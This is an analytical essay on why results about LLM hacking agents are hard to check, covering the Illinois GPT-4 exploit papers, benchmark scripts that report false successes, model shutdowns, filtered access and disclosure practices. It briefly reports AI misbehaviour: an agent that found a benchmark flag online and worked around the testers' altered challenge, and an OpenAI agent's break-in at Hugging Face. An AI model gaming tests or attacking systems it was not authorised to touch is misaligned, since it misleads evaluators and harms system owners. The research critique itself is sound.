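Running each participant's agent many times would show how good each agent was, though it would not make up for having too few participants. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attacks by four models. Claude listed the files on a server in 61% of its runs and Gemini in 85%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But when two models read stored passwords in 60% and 52% of their runs, the difference was not statistically significant. Five runs per agent, as in the Illinois studies, would reveal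 only very large differences.

The researchers should also report the results separately by skill level because, on Shevlane and Dafoe's account, the code should help moderately skilled participants most. The study would be worth repeating with a small downloadable model, since the scaffold might make a bigger difference there.

If participants with only the paper caught up within a day, withholding would delay attackers by about a day. If most of them never got an agent to work, withholding would offer real protection against people like them. Even then, the study could overstate the benefit, because one capable person could rebuild the agent and sell it to other criminals.

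As a first step that requires no recruiting, a research team could give a coding agent the text of its unpublished paper, ask for a working version of the scaffold, and run the copy and the original on the same targets. A poor copy would not prove much, since a skilled person might do better. But if the copy did about as well as the original, the team would know that the paper already gives attackers most of what the code would.

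## What outsiders lose when prompts and traces are withheld

Withholding prompts and traces leaves readers unable to answer basic questions about a result, whether or not it slows attackers down. Chris Rohlf ran into this problem when he reviewed the Illinois papers of February and April 2024. He couldn't tell how hard the February test websites were to break into. He also suspected that the April agent had copied exploits from the web, which would change the meaning of its 87% success rate, but the researchers had published nothing that could show whether he was right.

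### Gaps in the February paper

In his first review, Rohlf complained that he did not know what language the test sites were written in, how complex their logic was or which default settings were on. The same type of flaw can be trivial to exploit on one site and difficult on another, so without these details readers could not judge the paper's rating of each flaw as easy, medium or hard.

Fang and colleagues outline only a few runs. In one, they write, GPT-4 read "the source code" and learned from it how the site passed a visitor's input to its database, but it is unclear how the agent got that code. Rohlf inferred that the model could see the program behind the website, which outside attackers often can't, because companies seldom publish the code they write on top of an open-source framework. But the page might have displayed its own code, as some practice sites do. The trace of that run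 would show where the agent found the code.

Rohlf also wanted a comparison with existing tools such as sqlmap and Burp, which try many inputs in quick succession. The authors had tested neither, and outsiders could not run the comparison because they did not have the sites.

Fang and colleagues reported how many function calls the agent made in an average successful attack, from five for the shortest type of attack to 48 for the longest. Rohlf guessed that a function call was one request to the website. On that assumption, he found most of the numbers similar to or a little lower than he would expect from traditional tools. But Fang and colleagues use "function call" to mean the agent's use of a tool, and its tools included a Python interpreter. In a single call, the agent could have run a script that sent hundreds of requests. With the traces, Rohlf could have counted the requests.

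The prompt would have shown how much the agent knew about its task. The researchers say they simply asked GPT-4 to hack the website, without suggesting a type of attack, an instruction Rohlf found strangely imprecise. They also set a goal for each flaw, such as stealing private user information, but don't say whether the prompt mentioned it. If it did, the agent had a hint about where to look, since some attacks target a site's visitors and others its database. The researchers also say they made sure the six reference documents contained no specific instructions for attacking their sites, but a reader would need both the documents and the sites to confirm that.

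Rohlf was unfair to the paper in describing the flaw its agent found on a real website as not exploitable. The authors made the weaker claim that the flaw did no concrete harm, because the site did not record personal information.

### Public exploits for 11 of the 15 April flaws

Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the April flaws, most of them only a few lines long. He could reach each one through a link in the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue that adds details to CVE records. That link was often the first result on Google. The agent's tools included web search, so it could have found the exploits too.

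The agent succeeded on 13 flaws and failed on two. How many of its successes a public exploit could explain depends on whether the two it failed on had public exploits:

| The two flaws the agent failed on | Successes on flaws with a public exploit | Successes on flaws without one |
|---|---|---|
| Both had a public exploit | 9 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| One had a public exploit | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Neither had a public exploit | 11 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

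The last row is probably wrong. One failure was on Hertzbeat, the program with the Chinese description. Rohlf writes that this description contained a proof-of-concept exploit (a minimal attack that demonstrates a flaw). If he counted it among the 11, public exploits could explain nine or ten of the successes.

In every row of the table, however, the agent exploited at least half of the flaws for which Rohlf found no exploit. Copying from the web therefore doesn't easily explain the whole result, although four flaws are too few to show much about how good the agent was without help.

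One of the four must be ACIDRain, the database attack, because it has no CVE number and so no entry in the database Rohlf used. The academic paper on ACIDRain came out in 2017, and GPT-4 may have learned about the attack in training. Fang and colleagues don't explain what they gave the agent for ACIDRain in place of a CVE description.

Rohlf's count may include exploits that were not yet online when the agent ran. He published his review on 21 April, and four of the flaws had become public only in the middle of March. Dated traces would show which exploits the agent could have used.

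### Two explanations with different lessons

Fang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability" to exploit flaws, meaning one that weaker models lack entirely, but said this needed more investigation. Rohlf thought the agent was more like an intelligent scanner that finds existing code and joins it together. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* reported that GPT-4 had written the exploits, while Happe and colleagues write in *LLMs as Hackers* that it received exploit code along with the other details of each flaw. The April paper does not state that GPT-4 was given exploit code.

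Defenders would draw different lessons from these accounts. If the agent worked out its attacks from the descriptions, software becomes easier to attack as soon as somebody publishes a description of a flaw in it, even if the program is too obscure for anyone to write a public exploit. Owners have often had some time to install a patch before attackers could use the flaw. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. An agent that needs only the description could remove much of that delay.

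If the agent found and applied published exploits, system owners could first fix the flaws that already have public exploits, and would have more time to fix the others. People who publish exploits would also have more reason to wait until most users had installed the patch. The agent would still be a threat, because it would cheaply automate, at any hour, work that a person with modest skills would have to do by hand.

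The agent may have copied the idea from a published exploit and worked out the rest, since these exploits often have to be adapted to the address, login and settings of a particular target.

The figures in the April paper are consistent with the agent either copying the exploits that Rohlf found or writing its own attacks from the description. GPT-4 wrote about 1,700 tokens in an average run of 24.3 actions, or roughly 70 tokens per action, which is enough for a short command but not for a long program. An agent that copied the exploits would probably write short attacks, but so would one working from the description if the flaws were as simple as Rohlf says.

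The number of actions doesn't settle whether the agent had the exploit in front of it either. According to Rohlf, exploiting the flaw in alf.io, the ticket reservation system, seems to take only a request to one web address and a look at the reply. The agent needed an average of 35.2 actions, which is surprisingly many if it had the exploit. But an agent can spend most of its actions navigating a site. In one successful attack on a WordPress plugin, navigation took 70 of the 100 steps.

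### What the traces would show

The April traces would include the agent's web searches as well as its commands. Rohlf's explanation would be right for any run in which the agent opened an exploit and then sent the same code to the target, and wrong for any run in which it never looked beyond the CVE description. Only 30 of the 75 runs succeeded, so one person could probably read all the relevant traces in a few days.

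The traces might also explain the two failures. Fang and colleagues suspected that the Chinese text had confused the agent in the Hertzbeat case. When Rohlf used GPT-4 himself, it explained the Chinese description and sample code in detail, so the language was probably not the whole problem. He thought a better browser tool would easily have fixed the other failure, on the web application Iris, but he couldn't test this without the agent's code.

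Even complete traces do not show what a model remembers. Four of the 15 flaws became public before GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited all four. It could have reproduced an exploit from memory without searching for anything.

ProjectDiscovery's *Oh My Rogue Agent* describes a more recent case in which reading the records changed the meaning of a result. The security company was testing agents on challenges from a public benchmark and had left web search on for some of them. One agent recognised its target, looked up the challenge by name and found the flag, the secret text that proves a successful attack, in the public source code. Because the testers had altered the challenge, the agent then copied the original to a temporary folder, exploited the copy and took the flag from there. The testers discovered this when they looked into the run, and have seen the same behaviour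 with several other models. These models are much newer than GPT-4, so the case is not evidence of what happened in 2024, but it shows that an agent with web search may take the shortcut Rohlf described.

The question about the April agent is still open only partly because of secrecy. The researchers could have tested it directly by switching off web search and keeping the CVE description, but they removed the description instead. At $3.52 a run, repeating all 75 runs without web search would have cost about $264 in model fees, and they could have published the new success rate without revealing any prompt or trace.

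### Why Rohlf's failed attempt is inconclusive

In a small version of the missing test, Rohlf gave GPT-4 only a CVE description, and it failed to exploit the flaw. He explains that the description omits a particular file descriptor (a number a program uses to refer to an open file) that the public exploits include. He doesn't clearly identify the flaw, but this detail fits the one in the container program runc that lets an attacker escape from a container through a leaked file descriptor.

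The April agent exploited runc in an average of 10.6 actions, fewer than for any other target. Rohlf's explanation is plausible, since a web search would have given the agent the missing file descriptor number. But these numbers are usually small, so the agent could also have tried several in its terminal until one worked.

His failure doesn't refute the April result. He did not have the original prompt or scaffold, and he doesn't mention giving GPT-4 a terminal or letting it learn from failed attempts. He also doesn't report how he worded his request or how often he tried, so nobody can repeat his test exactly either. Even the original agent failed in 60% of its runs. If it had failed at that rate on runc, a single failure would have been more likely than not, and five in a row would have happened about 8% of the time.

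Someone who rebuilt the whole agent could still fail to reproduce its results for reasons unrelated to whether the original claim was true. In the February experiment, removing the reference documents and the detailed prompt cut GPT-4's pass at 5 from 73.3% to 13%, or from 11 flaws to two. Outsiders who rebuilt that agent with a poor prompt and badly chosen documents might also have scored 13% and wrongly concluded that the published figure was false.

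A successful rebuild would be more informative than a failed one. If the rebuilt agent worked with web search switched off, that would show that GPT-4 could exploit such flaws from their descriptions, whatever the original agent had done. If it failed, the researchers could reply that their prompt was better. They might well be right, but nobody could tell without the prompt, so the April claim is very hard to refute. It is also hard to confirm in full, because success with a different prompt would not show that the researchers had counted their own successes correctly.

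Some experts therefore discount the figure. Shanchieh Yang, director of research at the Rochester Institute of Technology's Global Cybersecurity Institute, told Gregory (2024), in an interview for IBM, that 87% "may be an overstatement". He said that as a reviewer he would have rejected the claim as too general. Results with an LLM depend on the prompts, he said, and without the code "we don't know what was actually used". He also wondered whether a human had helped the agent. The authors describe it as autonomous, but readers can't verify that. Yang also questioned the number of attempts, which is less fair because the authors state that they ran the agent five times on each flaw and give the success rate per run.

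Researchers who build competing agents also lose a point of comparison. Happe and colleagues compare seven systems in *LLMs as Hackers*, and mark all three Illinois papers as not reproducible for lack of code and prompts. They had to guess from the description and diagrams that the February agent resembled their own early prototype. For the June paper, they estimated success rates from the height of bars in a chart, and they warn that their figures may be slightly off. They call the three papers highly relevant but think that the missing parts reduce their impact. (Their own agent is the only one of the seven that they mark as fully reproducible.)

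### How much an independent team could rebuild

Withholding the prompt can reasonably be defended, at least for the April paper, which names the targets and tools and outlines the prompt. A team rebuilding the agent could also roughly check its version against the average number of actions reported for each flaw. If the rebuilt agent also needed about 11 actions for runc and nearly 50 for the harder WordPress flaw, the two agents would probably be working in similar ways. The paper also offers the prompt on request, and Rohlf doesn't say in either of his reviews whether he asked for it.

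An independent team would spend much of its effort setting up the targets. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* that reproducing a single web vulnerability by hand often takes days or weeks. The team would have to do this for most of the 15 flaws, although the Illinois group already had a working copy of every target. Publishing those copies would have saved other researchers much of this work.

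It is unclear whether anyone has rebuilt the April agent and run it on the same 15 flaws. In the revised version of the June paper, the Illinois group reports that its team of agents did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent frameworks on 14 flaws, but that work can't replace an independent rebuild because several of the same researchers ran both experiments.

### Later tests on similar flaws

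Liu and colleagues ran a larger test with agents that anyone can download. They collected 80 web application flaws and built a working set-up for each. After trying 20 agents on three flaws, they ran the best three on all 80. Two of these, OpenHands and SWE-agent, are for programming, and the third, CAI, is for security testing. They ran each agent with three models from 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

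In the hardest task, the agent received the source code and the CVE description. It had to get the program running, find the flaw and exploit it within an hour. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 22.5% of the flaws in three attempts.

This is far below the April agent's 87%, but the April agent attacked software that the researchers had already set up. Many of Liu and colleagues' agents failed at this step, and the best set up only 38.8% of the programs. In a separate task closer to the April experiment, Liu and colleagues supplied a running program and the exact location of the flaw, and the agent only had to write an exploit. The best agent triggered 21.3% of the flaws.

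The difference is large for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page, and for flaws that let an attacker run code on the server. Together, these two types made up more than half of the April set. In the task that started from source code, OpenHands with Claude succeeded on 16% of the cross-site scripting flaws and 8% of the code-execution flaws. The April agent, with an older model, exploited four out of five and three out of four, respectively.

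Part of the explanation may be that the April agent had a browser. Liu and colleagues did not give their agents one, which made it hard to log in to many applications. Their agents also did over a third worse when given incomplete login information, and the April prompt may have contained login information. Alternatively, the 15 April flaws may have been unusually easy, or the April agent may have used the public exploits. Outsiders could test whether the flaws were easy by running one of the open agents on them, but they would need the original prompt and traces to judge the other possibilities.

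Newer models seem able to exploit some flaws without a ready-made attack, which Rohlf doubted was possible for GPT-4. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits on its own when tested on 18 recent Firefox patches. This is the company's account of its own model, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4 could do the same in early 2024.

How the April agent reached 87% still matters to anyone who uses that figure as a baseline for measuring progress. If the agent mostly applied published exploits, models have acquired a new skill since then. If it already worked from the descriptions, models have improved at something they could do two years ago, and the change has been more gradual than the later results suggest.

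## Why published code is not enough for replication

If the Illinois group had published its traces in 2024, outsiders could have answered most of Rohlf's questions by reading them. Rerunning the agents would have been harder, even with the prompts and code. Published code often fails to run, and code that does run may report a successful attack when nothing was exploited. The result also depends on a model that its provider can change, retire or restrict. Withholding is therefore only part of the reason that work on hacking agents is hard to replicate.

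### Materials that don't run

In August 2026, Chen searched for papers from 2023 onwards in which LLMs reproduce, exploit or repair real vulnerabilities. Of 552 candidates, 104 qualified, and 59 of those (57%) had materials that anyone could download. In Happe and Cito's audit, a smaller share of papers (39%) had published code, but the audit covered only agents that attack, whereas Chen also included tools that repair vulnerabilities.

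Of the 18 sets of materials that Chen then tried to run, ten worked as supplied and an eleventh worked after a small repair. The repairs took between seven seconds and just over two minutes because Chen only installed missing software. Someone willing to spend a week on the other seven might have got some of them to work. But four sets depended on outside services or data that installing software could not supply. At least three of the seven failures were penetration-testing systems: PentestGPT, AutoPT and ReaperAI.

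The code for these seven papers was public. If it had been withheld, readers might have blamed secrecy for a problem that poor packaging would have caused anyway.

### Exploits that "succeed" on repaired software

A program that runs to the end can still give the wrong answer. Chen examined this in a public benchmark that Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino released in 2025. Each of its 102 cases has a script that sets up vulnerable software, attacks it and reports the outcome. The three researchers claimed success in 71 cases.

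One case concerns CVE-2021-31162, a flaw in Rust's standard library that is present in version 1.51 and fixed in version 1.52. The script reported success on version 1.51, as expected. For the patched-version check, Chen ran the same script on version 1.52, and it reported success again, although the flaw was gone. The test program crashes on purpose, and the script had counted that crash as proof of the attack. Anyone who ran only the vulnerable version would have had no reason to doubt the result.

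Chen reached a verdict on 30 cases, and in 20 of them the sign of success also appeared on the patched version. In 16 cases, Chen could also compare the attack with harmless input, and seven scripts reported success for both. Some scripts reported failure when the attack had worked. This happened with an attack on Log4j, a widely used logging library, because the script checked for a file that the attack never created.

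Passing the patched-version check doesn't prove that an exploit is genuine. Of the ten cases that passed, five gave a signal that did not match the known behaviour of the flaw, and two more reacted the same way to harmless input. Only two cases passed every check, one of them the Beego exploit. The other hundred may not all be false, because Chen could not apply every check to most of them.

Chen worked alone, calls the results exploratory and took all 30 verdicts from this one benchmark, so two-thirds is not an estimate for the whole field. The figure may be too high even for the benchmark. Some test systems were so old that their suppliers had stopped issuing fixes, so the supposedly patched version may still have contained the flaw. Chen counted some of these systems among the 20 but doesn't say how many.

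Chen could find these errors because the benchmark's authors had published their scripts. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script names a different CVE from the folder it is in, which anyone can see without running it. The authors' notes also show that they had not compared most of their successes with the specific behaviour of each flaw. If they had published only their success rate, readers could not have discovered any of this.

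Fang and colleagues judged the successes of their April 2024 agent by hand, which may well be more reliable than using a script. But nobody else can run that agent's exploits against the patched versions, a test that 20 of Chen's 30 cases failed, so the agent's 87% success rate has not been checked this way.

Chen's brief look at CVE-Bench also suggests that the Illinois group's later work is not fully open. The group describes a reference exploit for each of the 40 tasks, but Chen found an official solution to only one of them in the published files. That solution ran but failed the benchmark's own success test in Chen's set-up. It is unclear whether the group withheld the others for safety.

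### Unclear model versions

Correct code can still give a different result with a different model. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 about LLMs and security in *Chasing Shadows*. In 53 (74%), the authors did not identify their model precisely enough for others to be sure of using the same one. Nine more had this problem in part of the work. None of these authors discussed the problem.

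When published code doesn't identify the exact model, the usual cause is a name such as "GPT-4", which covers several dated versions, known as snapshots. Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hateful posts whose original report named the model only as GPT-4. A snapshot from June 2023 found 82% of the hateful posts, one from January 2024 found 41%, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, found 62%. The later models applied stricter criteria for what counts as hate.

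In another experiment, the researchers gave models a secret and tried to trick them into revealing it. Attacks succeeded 5% and 16% of the time on two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but close to 2% of the time on each of three snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of snapshot can therefore matter a lot or very little, and researchers can't tell which without testing. Neither experiment involved hacking, and hacking agents were not one of the six topics Evertz and colleagues used to sort the papers.

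The April 2024 paper shows how an unclear model version can affect the reading of a hacking result. Fang and colleagues name the model only as "GPT-4" and say its training data ended on 6 November 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo that day, and Crouse (2023) reported in *OpenAI DevDay* that the new model's training data ran to April 2023. Fang and colleagues may have mistaken the announcement date for the end of the training data. If so, the training data could have covered only two of the 15 flaws instead of four, because the other two became public in July 2023. The result would then be slightly more impressive than the paper claimed.

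### Prompts that suit one model

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change what an LLM does. Evertz and colleagues counted 23 of the 72 papers as using one fixed prompt for all models and experiments, or a prompt too vague for the task. In five of the 23, they thought this was likely but could not confirm it. They did not test the effect of wording themselves because others had already studied it extensively.

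A model can look weak because the researchers wrote their prompt with another model in mind. In the April experiment, GPT-4 was the only one of ten models to exploit anything. Because the prompt is secret, readers can't tell whether it gave the other nine a fair chance. Withholding it does real harm here, since others could adapt a published prompt to each model and rerun the comparison.

### Models that no longer exist

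OpenAI regularly shuts down old models, after which customers can't use them through its standard service. Its *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates for the GPT-4 snapshots and for the Assistants API, which the Illinois agents used.

| Model or service | Shutdown date | Use in the 2024 studies |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 | June |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026, but also listed for 23 October | Probably April |
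| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | Possibly February |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | Possibly February |
| Assistants API | 26 August 2026 | All three |

Only the model used in the June paper is certain, because Zhu and colleagues name the snapshot in the revised version. The date and prices in the April paper suggest that it used GPT-4 Turbo, whose first version was gpt-4-1106-preview. OpenAI lists this snapshot under two dates, but a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* writes that it has been unavailable since March. By November 2026, none of the five snapshots was still on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that all of them had been shut down on schedule.

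Researchers can therefore no longer rerun the June experiment exactly through OpenAI's standard service, and the same is almost certainly true of the other two. OpenAI says that developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through its sales team. A researcher would also need a replacement for the Assistants API. The replacement could affect the results, because the February agent relied on that API for planning and for managing what the model could see of its earlier actions.

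Because of these shutdowns, a prompt that is withheld and published later may come too late for an exact reproduction. If the April agent ran on gpt-4-1106-preview, anyone with the prompt and code could have rerun it on the original model for nearly two years. Today, they could only try the prompt on a different model. Traces remain useful after a model is shut down. If the Illinois group has kept the April agent's traces, it could still use them to settle whether the agent copied exploits from the web.

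Publishing everything at once doesn't keep a model available either. The Vienna researchers released the code and logs of their 2025 study of company networks, but the agent used o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI scheduled o1 to shut down on 23 October 2026 and later scheduled the last versions of GPT-4o to shut down on 14 January 2027. GPT-4.1, one of the three models in Liu and colleagues' test of 80 web flaws, is due to shut down the same day. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster schedule. It announced the January shutdowns three months ahead, so researchers can't count on having much time to reproduce a study.

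### Scores that depend on special access

Some models are available but refuse to do the experiment. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks used real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each task, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It had two hours to gain enough control of the target to read a secret text.

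The researchers counted a success only if the agent used the intended flaw, not an easier one it found. In the main tests, they switched off standard defences, such as placing programs at unpredictable positions in memory. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Secret obtained through any flaw | Success with the intended flaw | Success with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
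| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The researchers ran the main experiments under OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted access programmes, which turn off the filters that normally block such requests. When they restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, its successes fell from 120 to zero. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. In the rest, the agent explored the target but made no progress towards an exploit.

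An ordinary customer with the same tasks, the same model and the same prompt would therefore also score zero. That result would confirm that the filters work against a plain request, but would be useless for checking the 120. (The test used only the default prompt, so it doesn't show whether a determined attacker could get past the filters.)

Claude Mythos Preview's results are harder still to check. Wang and colleagues obtained them in collaboration with Anthropic, which had restricted public access to the model. The researchers also gave the model a file of instructions that the other models did not receive. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the paper's authors. According to Wang and colleagues, the academic authors designed the benchmark and the method, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access and helped to run some experiments. An independent team would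 need the companies' permission to test their models' scores.

Deciding whether an agent used the intended flaw also took judgement. Two other agents judged each run from its trace, and people settled the disagreements. On 58 runs that experts had labelled, the judge based on GPT-5.5 was right every time and the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 was right 56 times. In both errors, it accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Wang and colleagues used only the Claude judge for the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so a few of the 157 successes may be wrong. Outsiders would need the traces of those runs to check.

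The researchers supply every task in a container so that others can rerun it under the same conditions. They included only flaws that already had a patch, and they don't have a finished exploit for every task, which limits what an attacker could take from the collection. They promise to withhold material related to any new flaw or technique the tests reveal until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. The collection is well prepared for reuse, but a team without special access could not use it to repeat the highest scores.

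Researchers admitted to a programme can still run into refusals. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks even with the filters off, because it was trained to refuse some requests. Each score also comes from a single attempt per task, so even the same team could get a different result on a second run.

Vetted researchers also face the problem that models change or are shut down. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two levels of access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Their model names end in "latest", so OpenAI can presumably put a newer model behind the same name. A paper that gave only that name would repeat the problem that Evertz and colleagues found in most of their sample. In November, OpenAI gave less than three months' notice that it would shut down gpt-5.5-cyber-preview. It named the replacement only as the most capable cyber model available to each customer.

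### What open-weight models can replace

Researchers who use an open-weight model avoid many of these problems. They can keep and run their own copy, so no provider can retire it or filter their requests. Even without the model from the original study, an outside team can use an open-weight model to check that a scaffold runs, that the targets work and that the success test rejects a patched version. It can also compare two scaffolds on a model that stays the same.

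A team that uses an open-weight model still has to specify exactly which copy it ran. People often compress these models to fit on smaller computers, and distributors do this in different ways. Evertz and colleagues tried to trick CodeLlama, an open-weight programming model, into revealing a secret. They succeeded 14% of the time with one distributor's version and 63% with another's, although both used the same nominal level of compression.

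Tests on an open-weight model can't confirm the score of a particular closed model. If the open-weight model fails, the closed one may be better. When Zhu and colleagues at Illinois revised their June paper, they also ran their team of agents on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Neither exploited any of the 14 flaws, and Llama refused in 31% of cases, so even a model without a provider's filter may refuse the work. Open-weight models have improved since then, and a success with one would support the broader claim that an LLM agent can exploit such flaws, but it would not show that GPT-4 had done so in 2024.

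Training data also makes it hard to repeat the 2024 tests fairly with newer models. Most of the April flaws became public in early 2024, and any recent model's training data may now include the public exploits that Rohlf found for 11 of the 15. A team could avoid this by choosing flaws published after its model's training ended, but it would then be testing the general claim on new targets. To repeat the original test, it would need a model trained before 2024. The older open-weight models that Fang and colleagues tried meet that condition, but none of them exploited any of the flaws.

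## Ways to have a result checked without publishing the attack

Authors who think an agent is too dangerous to publish can have their result checked in other ways. They can show the withheld parts to a few trusted people, let an outside body run its own tests, or publish something now that readers can later compare with the full evidence. Each method checks only part of a claim, and readers have to trust somebody for the rest.

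A working exploit shows that somebody can break into a program, but not whether an agent wrote it without help or copied it from the web, or how many attempts failed first. A checker needs the traces to learn why an attack worked, and repeated runs to learn how often it would work again.

The same gap appears after a real attack. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could look for signs of the intrusion on its own machines, but OpenAI held the agent's instructions and the record of what the model wrote. Outsiders who want to know why the agent attacked depend on OpenAI to show them the full record. Somebody would have to repeat the original test in isolation to learn how often the attack would happen again.

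### Materials on request

The simplest method is to share the files on request, as the Illinois group offered to do with its prompts. The authors keep the files and decide whether to send them to a checker who asks. A checker who receives everything can rerun the agent and read its traces. But authors can ignore critics and help friends without the public knowing.

Promises of this kind have a poor record in other fields. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, by Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, covers 3,556 articles that 333 open-access journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors had stated that they were willing to share their data. When the team wrote to all of these authors, 254 replied and 122 (6.8%) supplied the data. Authors who had made no such statement were about as likely to share.

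Of the authors who sent no data, 1,538 never answered and 132 answered but sent nothing. The articles came from BioMed Central, a mainly biomedical publisher, so some authors may have had to protect patients' privacy. A two-page prompt is much easier to send than a clinical data set. But a hacking agent's author has to decide whether a stranger is who they claim to be, which is a good reason to put off replying. There seems to be no similar survey of hacking-agent papers.

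Promises to publish openly are not reliable either. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* cites a study of 7,750 biomedical papers in which 9% of the papers promised to make all data public and only 3% kept the promise. Authors could avoid both problems by depositing the files with an archive before publication, along with written rules on who may have them.

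### Confidential review and vetted access

In a confidential review, the authors give the secret files to a few reviewers, who run the agent on an isolated machine and report whether they got the same result. USENIX Security offers this for sensitive artifacts. Reviewers who also read the traces can judge why the attacks worked. The public has to trust the reviewers' competence and independence, so it helps if the reviewers publish a list of what they ran and what they were not allowed to see. It is unclear whether any hacking agent has been through such a review.

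Happe and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, borrowed from the oversight of dangerous biological research. Before publication, review boards would assess how likely a new security model is to spread and cause harm. The boards' purpose would be to judge how dangerous a result is, but because their members would already have the materials, they could also check the success rate.

Vetted access gives selected outsiders the tool itself. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. About 50 organisations had access, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's ability to build complete attacks was one of the main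 reasons for restricting it.

Partners like these can judge well whether a reported flaw is real because they know their own code. But Anthropic chose them to repair software, and nobody asked them to audit its claims. They can tell the public what the model found for them, but readers can learn little from that about how often it fails elsewhere. Anthropic also decides which of their verdicts to repeat. In an update on the project, it cites the security company XBOW, which called Mythos Preview a "significant step up over all existing models" on its web exploit tests. Readers would learn more from XBOW's full results, including the tests the model failed.

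### Partial and delayed release

Authors can also publish the harmless parts at once and the rest on a set date or after a vendor issues a patch. In a trace, they might black out the working exploit and any passwords but leave the web searches, failed attempts and order of events. Readers could then see whether the agent had looked up a solution, and a reviewer could compare the edited trace with the original to check that the authors had hidden nothing else.

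Anthropic's first technical account of Mythos Preview, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is a large example of partial release. It describes how the team searched for unknown flaws. They put the software and its source code in a container with no internet connection and started Claude Code with a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. One copy of the model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Other copies examined the files, starting with the most promising, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

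Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had patched them yet. Fang and colleagues did almost the reverse in April 2024, when they named their targets and kept the prompt secret. Anthropic had little reason to hide its plain prompt while it controlled access to the model.

Carlini and colleagues published full explanations of a few patched flaws. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anyone can compare the explanation with the old code and see that the flaw existed. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

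The published cases are unrepresentative. Carlini and colleagues explain that they could discuss only the simplest of their exploits for unknown flaws. To show more difficult work, they turned to known flaws in Linux. They gave the model a list of 100, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It built working exploits for more than half of those, and they wrote up two. Those two accounts show what the model can do at its best, but readers who want its failure rate have to infer it from the reported success rate of "more than half".

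In the same article, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview occasionally referred to exploit guides others had already published when it attacked some known Linux flaws. They therefore preferred unknown flaws as evidence, since the model could not have read about them in training. Rohlf had a similar worry about the April 2024 agent. However, authors have to keep unknown flaws secret for longest.

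Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims by default to publish details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, with exceptions. It has also published attacks in full when circumstances allowed. For example, an Anthropic researcher used Mythos Preview to find a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the company released a paper with demonstration code. HAWK is still a candidate in a competition to choose new standards, so it presumably had few users to protect.

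### Tests by an outside body

An outside body can build its own tests and run them on the model or agent without seeing the company's prompts or exploits. If it confirms the claimed ability, readers no longer depend on the company's way of counting successes, but they have to trust the outside body and trust that the company supplied the model or agent it described.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in this way. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. This is good evidence that the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. It doesn't confirm that Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in real software, because the institute did not repeat that search.

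Other outsiders have checked some of those flaws one at a time. Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce the model's findings before reporting them. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That figure includes flaws somebody had already reported and real bugs the maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic prioritizes the most severe findings, so the rate might differ for the 31,590 candidates the firms have not reviewed.

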